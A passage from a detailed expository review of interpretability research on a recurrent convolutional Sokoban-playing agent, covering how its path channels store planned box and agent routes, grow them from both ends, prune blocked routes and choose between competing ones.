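| Entity | 76.7% | 70.7% |
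| No label | 40.2% | 15.5% |

The present board accounts for nearly all of what the regression can explain in the entity channels, whereas most of what it can explain in the box and agent channels depends on moves that have not happened yet. According to the paper's text, the correlation from present features is below 20% for all channels, but its table shows correlations of at least 20% for the entity, combined and box groups. The contrast between present and future features is still large.

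A correlation of 66% corresponds to somewhat less than half of the variance, so the features miss much of what even the box channels contain. The correlations for individual box channels range from 36% for L2H15 to 86% for L1H27. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the figures as lower bounds because their features are either on or off, while a channel's activation can build up gradually and can represent a route that the network later rejects. For the unlabelled channels, the correlation rises by about 25 points when the regression includes future moves. This suggests that some of these channels also carry information about the route, though nobody has been able to say in what form.

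The researchers also measured directly how well each channel predicts moves a given number of steps ahead, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen square where the predicted move happens has a stronger activation than a randomly chosen square where it doesn't. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Together, the box and agent channels stay above 95% for moves up to 50 steps ahead, and several of them exceed 99% for the next move.

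These AUC scores are not comparable with the probes' F1 scores, although they are higher. AUC depends only on how the squares are ranked. At an AUC of 95%, one in twenty wrong squares still ranks above a typical correct one, or about three squares on a playable area of 64. If those squares crossed the threshold, F1 would count them as false arrows.

### Separate channels for soon and later

Short-term channels are accurate for roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover the later moves until the end of the episode, so no single channel covers the whole range of 50 moves.

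The network needs both short-term and long-term channels when boxes cross the same square at different times. Suppose one box will soon move right across a square and another will later move down across it. With only one channel per direction, the network would have to activate both "right" and "down" on that square, and those activations wouldn't show which move comes first. Keeping both active would also be difficult, because the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square. The long-term channels aren't subject to this inhibition, so "down" can stay active in its long-term channel while "right" is active in its short-term channel.

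The researchers looked for this pattern in six of the channels for down, averaging over squares from which the agent pushed a box in another direction before a later push down. The long-term channels L0H14, L0H20 and L1H14 were active well before the first box had passed. The short-term channels L0H2, L1H17 and L1H19 became active only afterwards, when the long-term channels transferred the move to them. The long-term activation then faded. The other directions behave the same way, except that the long-term signal for up does not fade.

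Bush and colleagues' box push direction label records only the next push off each square. A probe trained on that label isn't trained to detect later pushes, even if the activations encode them, so the decoded plans can't show whether their network also represents later crossings separately. FAR.AI's network distinguishes only "next" from "later". If boxes crossed a square three times in three directions, that distinction presumably wouldn't give the order of the last two crossings.

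Seven of the 20 box channels are long-term, meaning that they store later pushes, and there is at least one for each direction. Only one of the ten agent channels, L2H21, is long-term, and it stores later moves to the right. This fits the finding that probes decode box routes more accurately than agent routes, although combined channels may store some of the agent's other later steps.

### Why there are so many copies

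The network has six channels for pushes down, although one short-term and one long-term channel would be enough to store the information. Some of the duplication lets routes grow faster. Kernels between path channels extend a route by passing activation from one square to the next, once per layer update. If only one layer held the route, it would grow by one square per tick from each end, or three squares per move. With copies in all three layers, each layer can continue from where the previous one stopped, so the route can grow by the full nine squares per move that the kernels allow. Taufeeque and colleagues say that giving each layer its own representation of the plan increases the depth of the search.

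The copies are unevenly distributed, so routes may often grow more slowly than that. The middle layer has no channel just for pushes up, and the top layer has none just for pushes down. Combined channels may fill these gaps, since L1H8 responds to pushes both up and down, and L2H18 to pushes down and to the left. Speed also can't explain every copy, because L1H17 and L1H19 are both short-term channels for down in the same layer, where a second copy doesn't extend the route any further. In their notes, the researchers tentatively describe L1H19 as a "follower".

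### Erasing what the channels have stored

A channel could predict future moves without storing them if the network recomputed the whole route from the board at every move. To test for storage, the researchers ran the network on the previous observation alone, starting from an empty state. They then put the resulting hidden-state values into a chosen group of channels in the normal run. These channels kept what the network can compute from the board in a single move but lost everything they had accumulated over earlier moves.

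| Channels whose stored values were erased | Fall in solve rate, medium levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| Random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The comparison between the two sets of 37 channels matters most because the sets are the same size. Erasing memory from the path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing it from the other set. The network therefore stores much of what it needs for difficult levels in the path channels, and it can't rebuild all of that information in one move.

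Erasing the random subset left 22 path channels with their stored values, yet it reduced performance by more than two thirds as much as erasing all 59 did. The copies evidently do not back one another up. Mixing fresh values with old ones may itself also have hurt performance, by putting two different versions of a route into the same layer.

The network normally solves 76.6% of the medium validation levels. With all path channels erased, it still solved about a third of them if the drop in its solve rate is relative, or about a fifth if the drop is in percentage points. It can therefore solve some difficult levels while rebuilding its route at every move.

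A channel can be important even if erasing its memory causes only a small loss. Ablating L1H10, an entity channel that marks targets and boxes, changed the agent's play on 18 of 20 levels. The network can read the positions of targets and boxes from the board at any time, so it needs the channel's current value but not its history. The experiment also tests the 59 path channels together, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the 30 channels with a single clear direction and how much from the 29 combined ones.

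It is less clear how much the unlabelled channels matter. The researchers describe them in one place as not very useful, but elsewhere call them heuristics and say they are sometimes important, apparently on harder levels. They are confident that the unlabelled channels affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, because those predict the next move almost perfectly. But accurate prediction does not rule out another connection between the unlabelled channels and the output.

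### What the probes were reading

The path channels explain how the earlier probes on FAR.AI's network could work. A probe for DOWN can predict well by summing L1H17 with a negative weight, L0H2 with a positive weight, and some long-term channels. Training gives weight to any activation that improves the prediction, so the probes also picked up channels that merely vary with the route.

The shifts between channels probably make this worse. A probe that reads one position gets L1H17's value for the correct square but L0H13's value for the square below. Because routes are continuous, the neighbour's value still helps predict the route on the correct square, so the probe can learn to use it. An edit along the probe's weights would then also change the plan on the wrong square. This may be one reason edits through the probes were less reliable.

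The channels and the probes of Bush and colleagues both mark the square that a box leaves. For the agent, most channels mark the square it leaves, while the probes' agent approach direction marks the square it enters. The exception among the channels is L2H5, which, according to the researchers' notes, marks squares that the agent will enter moving right.

In the earlier corridor example, agent approach direction gives the agent's starting square the label LEFT, but the agent next leaves that square by moving RIGHT. If the channels mark the squares that moves leave from, the next move is available at the agent's position on every board, and the network does not have to trace the route to find it. In the network of Bush and colleagues, however, probes read the approach direction somewhat better than the exit direction, so the two networks may store the agent's route differently.

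## How routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets

In the decoded plans of the network that Bush and colleagues studied, routes begin as short runs of arrows that form beside boxes and targets during the first few moves of a level, then lengthen until they join. Runs that start at a box grow forward, in the direction the box will travel, while runs that start at a target grow backward, from the last push of the route to the earlier ones.

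The researchers handmade levels in which this growth is easy to see, and published five examples each of forward, backward and parallel growth. All fifteen show only the box routes. The agent's path often crosses itself, which makes it hard to tell why a square was added to it.

In one of these levels, a route grows forward from the bottom-right box until it meets a second piece, which has grown backward from the top-right target. The researchers read these arrows from the first layer, once per move. In another level, they read the third layer at every tick. Between the first and fifth ticks, a route extends backward from the lower-right target to the lower-right box, so it is complete before the network has finished computing its second move. In a third level, the pieces leading to the two topmost targets both get longer at the third tick.

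Planning algorithms normally extend one candidate at a time, but a convolutional network that can extend one route can extend several in the same update with almost no extra computation, because it applies the same kernels to every square at every update.

Bush and colleagues describe all this evidence as qualitative. They chose the examples and designed the levels, and they did not count how often routes grow from each end. The routes might also just seem to grow inward, because the pictures show an arrow only where the probe scores a direction higher than NEVER. If a whole route strengthened at once, but more slowly in the middle, the arrows at its ends would appear first.

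The pattern is also easy to miss. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and the research question from Bush and colleagues' paper, but withheld its findings. Over three runs, the teams rediscovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings, but never found that routes grow from both ends. Chung is an author of both papers. The teams generally found similar labels to probe for but struggled to explain how the network used them, so their failure is better evidence about the AI researchers than about the Sokoban network.

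Taufeeque and colleagues found stronger evidence in the weights of FAR.AI's network, where some kernels start routes at boxes and targets and others extend those routes forward and backward.

### How the encoder starts a route

The first activations come straight from the picture of the board, through the single 9x9 kernel that the encoder's two convolutions form together with a gate's own. If $x$ is the picture, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the encoder's kernels and $w_1$ and $w_2$ its constants, the encoded board is

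$$e = W_2 * (W_1 * x + w_1) + w_2 .$$

The contribution of the encoded board to gate $q$ is then

$$E_q * e = M_q * x + m_q, \qquad M_q = E_q * W_2 * W_1, \qquad m_q = E_q * (W_2 * w_1 + w_2),$$

which is exact except near the edges of the board. Two stacked kernels of widths $m$ and $n$ act like a single kernel of width $m+n-1$, so $M_q$ is $4+4+3-2=9$ squares wide.

The merged kernel is much easier to interpret than its parts. It has one grid of weights for each of the picture's three colours. The agent is green, boxes are brown and targets are red, so a researcher can see directly which object, at which distance and on which side, raises or lowers a gate.

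Taufeeque and colleagues examined the merged kernels that feed the $o$ gates of the bottom layer's box channels. In a channel that represents pushes to the right, a box raises the activation on squares to its right, where it would travel if pushed that way. A target raises the activation on squares to its left, from which a box would arrive. The agent has a similar effect to a box. The kernels for the other three directions follow the same rule, so the network begins with a short route segment leading away from each box and another leading towards each target.

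An individual channel can start routes at only one end. The merged kernel for L0H17, one of the channels for pushes to the right, starts routes only on the squares of the agent and the boxes, so other channels for the same direction have to supply the part that starts at the target.

These first pieces can already make up most of a short route. Suppose a target lies a few squares to the right of a box and equally far below it, on open floor. Pieces run right and down from the box, and back left and up from the target. The four pieces meet at two corners and outline two L-shaped routes, one going right and then down, the other down and then right. In a level with two such routes, the researchers could see both by the second tick of the first move.

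### Straight extensions and turns

Longer routes need the plan extension kernels, which act on the path channels at every layer update. Some pass a route from a layer's previous state to its new state, and others pass it from one layer to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these kernels as encoding a change in position. If a box moves right from one square, the kernel activates the square to the right, where the box will stand next.

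The simplest kernels are the linear ones, which connect channels for the same direction. For pushes to the right, the forward kernel activates a square if its left neighbour is active, since a box coming from the left will probably keep going. The backward kernel activates a square if its right neighbour is active, since a box must reach that neighbour before it can be pushed right from it. The two kernels are mirror images, so the forward kernel for "right" has the same shape as the backward kernel for "left".

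Turn kernels connect channels for different directions. If a box moves right onto a square, its next push may be down, so "right" on the left neighbour adds some activation to "down" on the square itself. The same kernel handles turns in backward growth. If a box has to leave a square to the right, it may have been pushed down from the square above, so "right" on a square adds activation to "down" on the square above it.

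The researchers describe these kernels in words and pictures. As an idealised formula, let $a_d(s)$ be the activation for direction $d$ on square $s$, corrected for the channel's sign and shift, and let $s+d$ be the next square in that direction. The input that this activation receives at one update is roughly

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_d(s) ={}& \alpha\,\big[a_d(s-d) + a_d(s+d)\big]\\
&+ \beta \sum_{k \perp d} \big[a_k(s-k) + a_k(s+d)\big] + r_d(s) - n_d(s).
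\end{aligned}
$$

The first bracket contains the forward and backward straight extensions, and the second contains the forward and backward turns from the two perpendicular directions $k$. The term $r_d(s)$ is the starting activation from the encoder, and $n_d(s)$ collects the negative contributions that stop a route.

In FAR.AI's network the linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so $\alpha > \beta$. A growing route therefore tends to continue straight and to turn mainly where something blocks it. Suppose a box is travelling right and reaches a square with a wall to its right. All along the route, the turn kernels have added weak support for "up" and "down", but "right" was stronger. At the wall, a negative contribution suppresses "right", and one of the other directions can become the strongest.

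A turn can also form on open floor where pieces of two routes cross. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for their conference talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report that the kernels first extend a route along each direction, then add turns near walls or near squares where a perpendicular direction is active. In an L-shaped route, for example, the piece from the box supplies "right" up to the corner and the piece from the target supplies "down" from there. The turn kernel connects them by strengthening "down" on the corner square.

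The formula also suggests why a joined route is more stable than one with a loose end. A square in the middle of a straight route receives support from both neighbours, while the square at the tip receives it from only one. When two pieces meet, the squares at their tips support each other, so each then has support from both sides.

The agent's channels also have forward and backward linear extension kernels. These build the walking paths between the agent and the boxes, and the extension stops at the agent's square and at the boxes.

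The real weights are less regular than the formula, and the clear forward and backward patterns come from averages over many kernels. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the individual kernels that connect one "down" channel to another, many showed the expected pattern but most did not. The average is still useful because a gate adds up the inputs from all channels. If several "down" channels are active on the same squares with similar strength, their combined effect depends on the sum of their kernels, which has the same shape as the average. But the channels are not always equally active, and the network then multiplies the gates together, so the average describes a general tendency and cannot predict every update.

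Routes tend to extend towards boxes and targets instead of spreading equally along every open path, but only when the box and the target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. These kernels don't explain this preference, and Taufeeque and colleagues list it among the things they do not yet understand. The encoder could account for some of it at short range, but its merged kernel spans only nine squares.

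### What stops a route

An extension kernel has no information about walls. By itself, it would extend a "right" route through a wall, past a target and on to the edge of the board. Other parts of the network prevent this by adding negative contributions on the squares where a route should end.

Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this with L1H13, a channel for pushes to the right in the middle layer. They took a level in which the route was already complete and split the input to the channel's $o$ gate into its sources. One source was L0H17, which holds the same route in the layer below. The forward and backward kernels applied to L0H17 produced positive activation that extended past both ends of the route, at the box and at the target. The encoder and the bottom layer's target channels added negative activation in the same places, which cancelled the excess.

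A stopping signal at a target ends the route there, because a box that has reached a target should stay. At a box, the signal stops a backward-growing route at the place where the first push begins. At a wall, it removes pushes that the rules do not allow. These signals come either from the encoder, which takes the picture as input, or from the entity channels, which mark objects such as targets.

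These contributions mostly prevent a route from growing where it should not. The extension kernels can also carry negative values back along an existing route, which lets the network remove it.

The stopping signals and the extension kernels together make most of the growth follow the rules of the game, so Taufeeque and colleagues call the kernels a transition model. In planning, a transition model specifies which situation follows from which action. The one in this network leaves out some of the rules. To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it, but the turn kernels connect "right" to "down" without checking whether the agent can get there. A route that looks continuous on the map may therefore be impossible to carry out.

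### A corridor of seven squares

A simplified example shows the benefit of growing a route from both ends. A straight corridor has a box on square 1 and a target on square 7, and the agent stands to the left of the box. The box needs six pushes to the right, one from each of squares 1 to 6. In this example, the encoder activates "right" only on the box's square and on square 6, next to the target, and each update extends a piece of the route by exactly one square. The table shows where "right" is active.

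| Extensions so far | Growth from both ends | Growth from the box alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 5 and 6 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 1 to 6, complete | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | complete | 1 to 4 |
| 4 | complete | 1 to 5 |
| 5 | complete | 1 to 6, complete |

Growing the route from both ends takes two extensions, while growing it from the box alone takes five. A straight route of $n$ pushes, with $n$ at least 2, takes $(n-2)/2$ extensions, rounded up, from both ends and $n-1$ from the box alone, so the two-sided method needs about half as many updates. After the last extension, the stopping signals have to prevent the forward kernel from activating square 7 and the backward kernel from activating the agent's square.

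In FAR.AI's network, this corridor might need no extensions. The merged encoder kernel can activate squares several steps from the box and from the target, so the first pieces may already overlap. Activations vary in strength, although the table treats each square as either on or off. They tend to weaken as a route gets longer, and strengthening the kernels lets the network complete longer routes on large boards.

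The same step-by-step growth biases the network toward short routes. When two routes start growing at the same time, the one with fewer squares to fill usually connects first, so the network doesn't need to compute their lengths.

### How fast routes grow in practice

With copies in every layer, a route could in principle grow by nine squares per move from each end. In the only published measurement, Taufeeque and colleagues saw much slower growth. On a 20x20 board, routes reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four moves.

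They present this as evidence that copies of a route in several layers speed up its growth. But four moves contain twelve ticks, so a single layer that added one square per tick could have extended the route by twelve squares, in addition to the few that the encoder would have supplied at the start. The measurement is consistent with faster growth through several layers, but it can be explained without it. The board was also much larger than any in training, and a fading signal would slow growth on a board that size.

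Experiments on other recurrent networks offer some indirect evidence that routes grow over successive layer updates. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained Sokoban agents that pass through their layers only once per move, and used the probes of Bush and colleagues to predict where the agents would walk. They set the probes' thresholds so that about 93% of the predicted moves were correct, then compared how many of the actual moves the probes found. At first the probes found more in a four-layer network than in a two-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves. The two agents played almost equally well.

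One would expect this if each layer update adds a little to the plan and the state carries the result forward. But the comparison covers the plan as a whole, so it does not show where on the board the new arrows appeared.

### Why growth from both ends suits Sokoban

Most planning agents in reinforcement learning search forward from the current situation. Searching backward as well requires specifying the possible end situations, which is hard in many tasks. In Sokoban, a search can start from either end, because every route begins at a box and ends at a target. Bush and colleagues point out that one of the best Sokoban programs that does not use deep learning also plans forward and backward.

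The agent also needs to plan quickly, because it has to make its first move after only nine layer updates and an early push can ruin the level. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network learned to plan from both ends because this produces a usable plan sooner. This is plausible, but nobody has trained a comparable network that can grow routes in only one direction, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

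Growing a route from both ends saves the network about half its updates on a straight route, which helps because it has few updates before the first move. In an ordinary search, if every situation has $b$ possible successors and the solution takes $n$ moves, searching forward may require examining about $b^n$ situations. Two searches that meet halfway examine about $2b^{n/2}$, which is far fewer when $n$ is large. The network gains much less from working in both directions because its convolutions update all squares at every tick, however many routes are growing.

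The more basic difference is that A\* and similar algorithms expand whole board states, while FAR.AI's network extends routes. A board state records the position of the agent and every box. The algorithms take one state, generate the states that follow from each legal move, and then choose another state to expand. An open 8x8 area allows about 38 million arrangements of four boxes and an agent, and the network has no separate record for any of them. On the same area, one set of path channels for the four box directions has 256 values, which the routes for all the boxes share.

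In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network's behaviour resembles state-by-state search. If the network worked like A\*, it should need more thinking time on levels where A\* expands more states. They found no correlation between the two, and took this as a sign that the network works differently. The result fits what the weights show, but it is weak evidence on its own, because the number of states A\* expands also depends on how it estimates the remaining distance, and different levels might be difficult for another search algorithm.

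Growing routes square by square takes little computation because it leaves out most of the board state, but this also causes errors that a search through whole states would avoid. Such a search moves one box at a time and tracks the positions of all the others. In the network, the routes of different boxes grow in parallel. Two routes can lead to the same target, or one box can end up blocking another's path, and the extension kernels will still complete both routes.

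## How the network drops a blocked or competing route

Routes that grow in parallel, with no check on the whole board, will sometimes conflict or be impossible to carry out. In some decoded plans that Bush and colleagues published, such a route appears in the first few ticks, and then a better one replaces it. The researchers treat these revisions as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, the second condition in their definition of planning.

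### Revisions in the decoded plans

One of the researchers' handmade levels has a box at the upper left, a target near the centre and a corridor leading from one to the other. At the first tick, the box arrows run down into the corridor and along it to the target. This route is short, but the agent can't complete it. To push the box right along the corridor, the agent would have to stand on the box's left, and a box in the corridor would block the way there. It would also cut the agent off from another box and target at the lower left. Within the first two moves, a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces these arrows. The researchers read the plan from the second layer at each of the six ticks in those moves.

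They show four more levels of this kind. In one, the agent would have to get below a box at the mouth of a corridor to push it up, and in another it would have to get above a box to push it down. In all five levels, the box would have a clear path, but the problem seems to be that the agent can't stand where it would need to push from.

The second kind of revision occurs when two boxes are routed to the same target. In the clearest example, also from the second layer, the arrows for the first three ticks lead both the upper-left and lower-left boxes to the leftmost target. The upper-left box can't reach any other target, so the level becomes unsolvable if the lower-left box takes that one. During the fourth and fifth ticks, the lower-left box's route changes to lead to one of the targets at the top, while the upper-left box keeps its route.

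Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent has learned that a target can hold only one box. The example fits this conclusion, and the box that changes its route is the one that has an alternative. But the pictures would look the same if the network had found a stronger route for the lower-left box without representing the conflict.

The published evidence consists of five examples of each kind of revision, all on handmade levels, with no count of how often the network makes or fails to make them. The earliest arrows might also come from activations that have not settled yet, rather than from a route the network considered and then rejected. Changing the board after a route has formed is a better test because the network then has a plan to revise.

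### Walls that appear and disappear

The walls of a Sokoban level normally stay fixed, so the agent never saw them change in training. Bush and colleagues added a wall square after the first move in five levels, each time on an obvious route between a box and a target. In one level, the decoded plan first takes the central box straight down to the central target. After the new wall blocks this route, the plan changes over the following moves to take the box left, down and then right to the same target. The plan adapts in all five levels, and the most roundabout new route goes right, down, left and up.

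In the reverse test, the researchers removed a wall square to open a better route, and the agent adapted in three of the five examples.

| Wall removed after | Old route | Better route | Did the plan change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | up, right, down | right | yes |
| Move 3 | right, up, left, down | left, up | no |
| Move 2 | left, up, right | right, up | yes |
| Move 2 | up and around a wall | a shorter route through the gap | no |
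| Move 1 | around a wall | down | yes |

Missing a new opening does less harm than missing a new wall, because the old route still solves the level, though it takes a few more moves. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops searching for alternatives to them. The timing slightly supports this, since an older route has had more time to become complete, and the agent switched to the new route in both cases where the opening appeared after the first move but not in the one where it appeared after the third. However, the two earlier openings also created straight routes, which may be easier to find. The pictures cover only the first six moves, so they would not show a later switch.

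### How a wall weakens the route that leads to it

Decoded plans show that a route has disappeared but not what removed it. In FAR.AI's network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the extension kernels, which build routes by passing activation between neighbouring squares, can also take them down. A kernel multiplies whatever value it receives by a weight. If the neighbouring square has a positive activation, the kernel adds support, and if the neighbour is negative, the same kernel subtracts it. ("Negative" here means negative after correcting for channels such as L1H17, which mark their routes with negative values.)

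Suppose a route to the right ends at a wall, and the wall makes the activation for "right" negative on the square at the end. The backward kernel carries this negative value to the square before it. With an illustrative weight of 0.5, a square between two active neighbours receives

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1,$$

but if the neighbour on the wall side has a value of −1, it receives

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0.$$

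The square loses its support and its activation falls. If its activation also becomes negative, it weakens the next square in the same way, and the weakening spreads back towards the box. When the first push of a route is impossible, the forward kernel can spread a negative value from that square towards the target.

This continues until the negative values reach a square where the route could have taken another direction. The turn kernels have already given that direction some support, so once the straight direction loses its activation, the other direction can become the strongest and start to grow.

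The negative contributions that stop a route at its target presumably do not erase the route, because the encoder adds positive activation to the squares leading up to a target but not to those leading up to a wall.

The post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier FAR.AI network that solved mazes in a similar way, by spreading negative values along corridors. At a junction, the network passes on a negative value if all the incoming values are negative and a positive value if any of them is positive. The mazes contain no loops, so this rule is enough to find the path between two goals. That work led to the Sokoban research. In Sokoban, routes can form loops and compete with one another, so removing dead ends is not enough.

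#### The backtrack level

Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated the process on a large 20x20 board they call the backtrack level. It has three decision points, D1, D2 and D3, where a route can continue in more than one direction. Slides from their conference talk show a route running from D1 through D2 and D3 to a wall. The last stretch is visible in L2H9, a long-term channel in the top layer for pushes to the right. Negative activation at the wall then travels back along the route, so the network can try another direction at an earlier decision point.

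To check that the negative values caused this, the researchers reran the level with the activation at the wall forced to be positive, and compared the two runs at the second tick of the tenth move. With the positive value, the route continued through the wall. The wall was still in the network's input image, but that was not enough to remove the route without the negative value in the path channel.

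One level could be a special case, so Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on 512 levels. They replaced the negative activation on a square with its absolute value and counted the intervention as a success if the activation on the neighbouring square of the route no longer fell.

| Channels | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 85.1% | 80.1% to 90.1% |
| Short-term | 48.9% | 45.6% to 52.2% |

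Negative neighbours account for most of the cases in which a route weakens in the long-term channels, but about half in the short-term channels. The researchers attribute this difference to the channels' functions. In a long-term channel, a negative value usually means that the network is removing a route. Short-term channels also become negative when another direction on the same square suppresses them, or when the network is avoiding a deadlock, a position from which it can no longer solve the level. Changing one neighbour's value would not remove those influences.

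They expect the short-term figure to rise if they exclude such cases, but have not reported doing so. Their explanation is reasonable. Until someone separates the cases, though, the evidence that negative values travel back along routes is much stronger for later moves than for the next few.

Pruning also depends on a balance between positive and negative signals. On a 40x40 version of the backtrack level, the researchers multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.4 to stop activations from fading over long distances. The route got stuck in a loop, and the network could not back out to explore other paths. Activations elsewhere on the board changed rapidly and erratically at every move. The change strengthened both positive and negative connections, so stronger kernels alone do not make the network better at dropping a route.

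### How one of two open routes wins

When no wall blocks either of two competing routes, the network chooses between them with a winner-takes-all mechanism, in which the directions on a square inhibit one another until only the strongest remains active. This inhibition acts only between short-term channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the kernels that connect the short-term box channels. In simplified form, the contribution to direction $d$ on square $s$ is

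$$v_d(s) = w_{dd}\,a_d(s) - \sum_{k \neq d} w_{kd}\,a_k(s),$$

where $a_d(s)$ is the activation for that direction, $w_{dd}$ is the weight with which it reinforces itself, and $w_{kd}$ is the weight with which direction $k$ inhibits it. All the weights in this formula are positive. Because the network repeats the operation at each update and squashes the results into a fixed range, a small lead can grow into a clear decision.

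A toy calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose "down" starts at 0.50 and "right" at 0.45. Each update adds the difference between the two values to the stronger direction and subtracts it from the weaker one, keeping both between 0 and 1.

| Updates | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Under this rule, two directions that start equal would stay equal. The real network avoids this tie because its weights differ between directions. "Down" reinforces itself more strongly than "right".

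The researchers built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are active at first, with similar values for "down" and "right" on the box's square. "Down" is slightly stronger, and it dominates that square by the third tick of the second move. The right-first route then fades. The choice depends only on a small difference in the network's weights.

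When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes remained active. This is good evidence that the two directions have to inhibit each other for the network to settle on one. The edit probably removed more than this inhibition, because the connections between those channels also help routes turn corners. But losing that help should have weakened the routes, so it does not readily explain why both remained active.

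The two routes share the box's square but then cross different squares, where their directions don't compete directly. The extension kernels probably remove the rest of the losing route. Once "right" is suppressed on the box's square, the squares further along that route lose the support from the box, and any negative value at the start can spread forward along them.

Competition on a single square also can't separate two routes that run down neighbouring columns, since both use the same direction on different squares. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the kernels that copy downward pushes from L1H17 to the agent channel L1H18 have weights of the opposite sign at their lower corners. Activity in one column can therefore weaken the same move in the next, which may help separate the routes.

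The researchers found that slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, can make the network switch to a different plan that is no better. They say they cannot yet explain this. The winner-takes-all mechanism amplifies small differences, which makes the sensitivity less surprising, but it doesn't explain where those differences come from.

### When a longer route beats a shorter one

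The network usually chooses the shortest route. This could be because it builds routes step by step, or because it stores and compares their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by starting the network with two unfinished routes already in its hidden state.

The left route was 13 squares long and the right route was 7. In the first run, each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network extended both to the target, but the left route arrived with stronger activation, and the network kept it and dropped the right one. In the second run, the left route needed three more squares and the right route needed two, and the network kept the right route.

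| Squares missing from the 13-square route | Squares missing from the 7-square route | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13-square route |
| 3 | 2 | 7-square route |

Each complete route was the same length in both runs, so a network that compared lengths should have chosen the 7-square route each time. Moving the longer route back by one square changed the result. The choice depended on how soon a route connected and, when both had the same distance left, on how strong it was on arrival. The researchers attribute the longer route's greater strength to the kernels that extend routes in a straight line.

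Under normal conditions the network starts both routes from scratch. In the idealised corridor, with growth from both ends, a route of 7 pushes is complete after three extensions and a route of 13 after six. The short route therefore connects three updates earlier, and in the experiment a lead of one square was enough for a route to win. Once a route has connected, the winner-takes-all mechanism strengthens it and suppresses the others. The preference for short routes can therefore come from the speed of growth, without the path channels storing length separately, although the training reward did penalise every move.

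The experiment used one level and an artificial starting state, so it doesn't show how often a longer route wins in ordinary play. It does suggest that a long, mostly straight route could beat a shorter one with many turns, because the turn kernels are weaker than the straight ones. A route that forms early could also persist after a better one becomes available.

That second possibility may explain why Bush and colleagues' agent sometimes ignored a missing wall. A new wall helps remove the old route by adding a negative signal to it, but a new opening leaves the old route intact, so the better route has to compete with one that is already established. The network would then behave as if it had marked the old route as complete, without storing any such mark. This explanation assumes that their network has the same kind of competition as FAR.AI's, which nobody has checked in these levels.

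### Revisions that the weights do not yet explain

The findings from FAR.AI's network explain how the network can pull a route back from a wall and how one of two routes for the same box can suppress the other. A wall added during play should have the same effect as any other wall, since the network receives a new picture at every move. The findings do not yet explain the impossible corridor route or the two boxes that share a target.

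In the corridor level, no wall blocks the box's path, but the route fails because the agent can't get behind the box. The extension kernels don't check for this, so some other part of the network would have to supply the negative signal. In simple cases this could be the encoder, which can detect a wall on the side from which the agent would have to push. The network would need more information about the level to recognise that a box will seal a corridor and cut off another box. Taufeeque and colleagues mention heuristics for avoiding deadlocks, and some of the unlabelled channels may contain the missing check.

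Reassigning a target is even harder to explain, because FAR.AI's network handles each box separately. Two routes to the same target can arrive from different sides, so they never compete for a square along the way. The known entity channels can mark a target as filled once a box is on it, but until then the target is empty, even if another route already leads to it.

The network might nevertheless resolve the conflict without detecting it. A route growing backward from the unused target could reach the box that has an alternative and replace the existing route on that box's square. The other box would keep its route because nothing competes with it. This would produce the right result in the example, but the new route would have to displace one that had already connected, which the longer-route experiment suggests is difficult. The idea could be tested by removing the unused target and checking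 whether both boxes keep their routes to the shared one. If one route still disappeared, the network would have to be detecting the conflict.

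## How the plan improves with more computation and more training

If a network builds its routes a few squares at a time, its plan should improve with more ticks before the first move. Researchers can test this with thinking steps, during which the agent stays still while the network keeps receiving the same picture and updating its state.

### Fifteen ticks before the first move

Bush and colleagues held their agent still for the first five moves of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 ticks before it could act. After each tick, they decoded the plan with 1x1 probes and compared it with what the agent then did. The macro F1 score rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers, for both the agent's route and the box pushes.

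This score measures how well the plan predicts the agent's behaviour, although the researchers treat it as a measure of the plan's quality. An agent that gradually settled on a bad route and then followed it would also produce a rising score. The researchers trained the probes only on activations from the third tick of each move, so a low score after the first or second tick could partly reflect the probes misreading unfamiliar input. That would not explain why the score keeps rising from one move to the next.

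Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of improvement in FAR.AI's network. They also measured the plan's length by adding up the lengths of the unbroken chains of arrows that start at boxes. During the thinking steps, the chains got longer and the F1 score rose, so the routes became more complete and more accurate.

### Corridors that need more thinking steps

If the network uses the extra ticks to extend routes, it should need more of them when the important part of the board is further away. Bush and colleagues tested this with their corridor levels, in which pushing the near box onto the near target seals off the box and target at the far end. The agent starts next to the near box, so it can make this mistake on its first move.

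They designed eight such levels, made versions of each with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, and added reflected and rotated copies to get 80 levels of each length. The table shows how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels of each length. The last column includes the three ticks of the first real move.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first real move |
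|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

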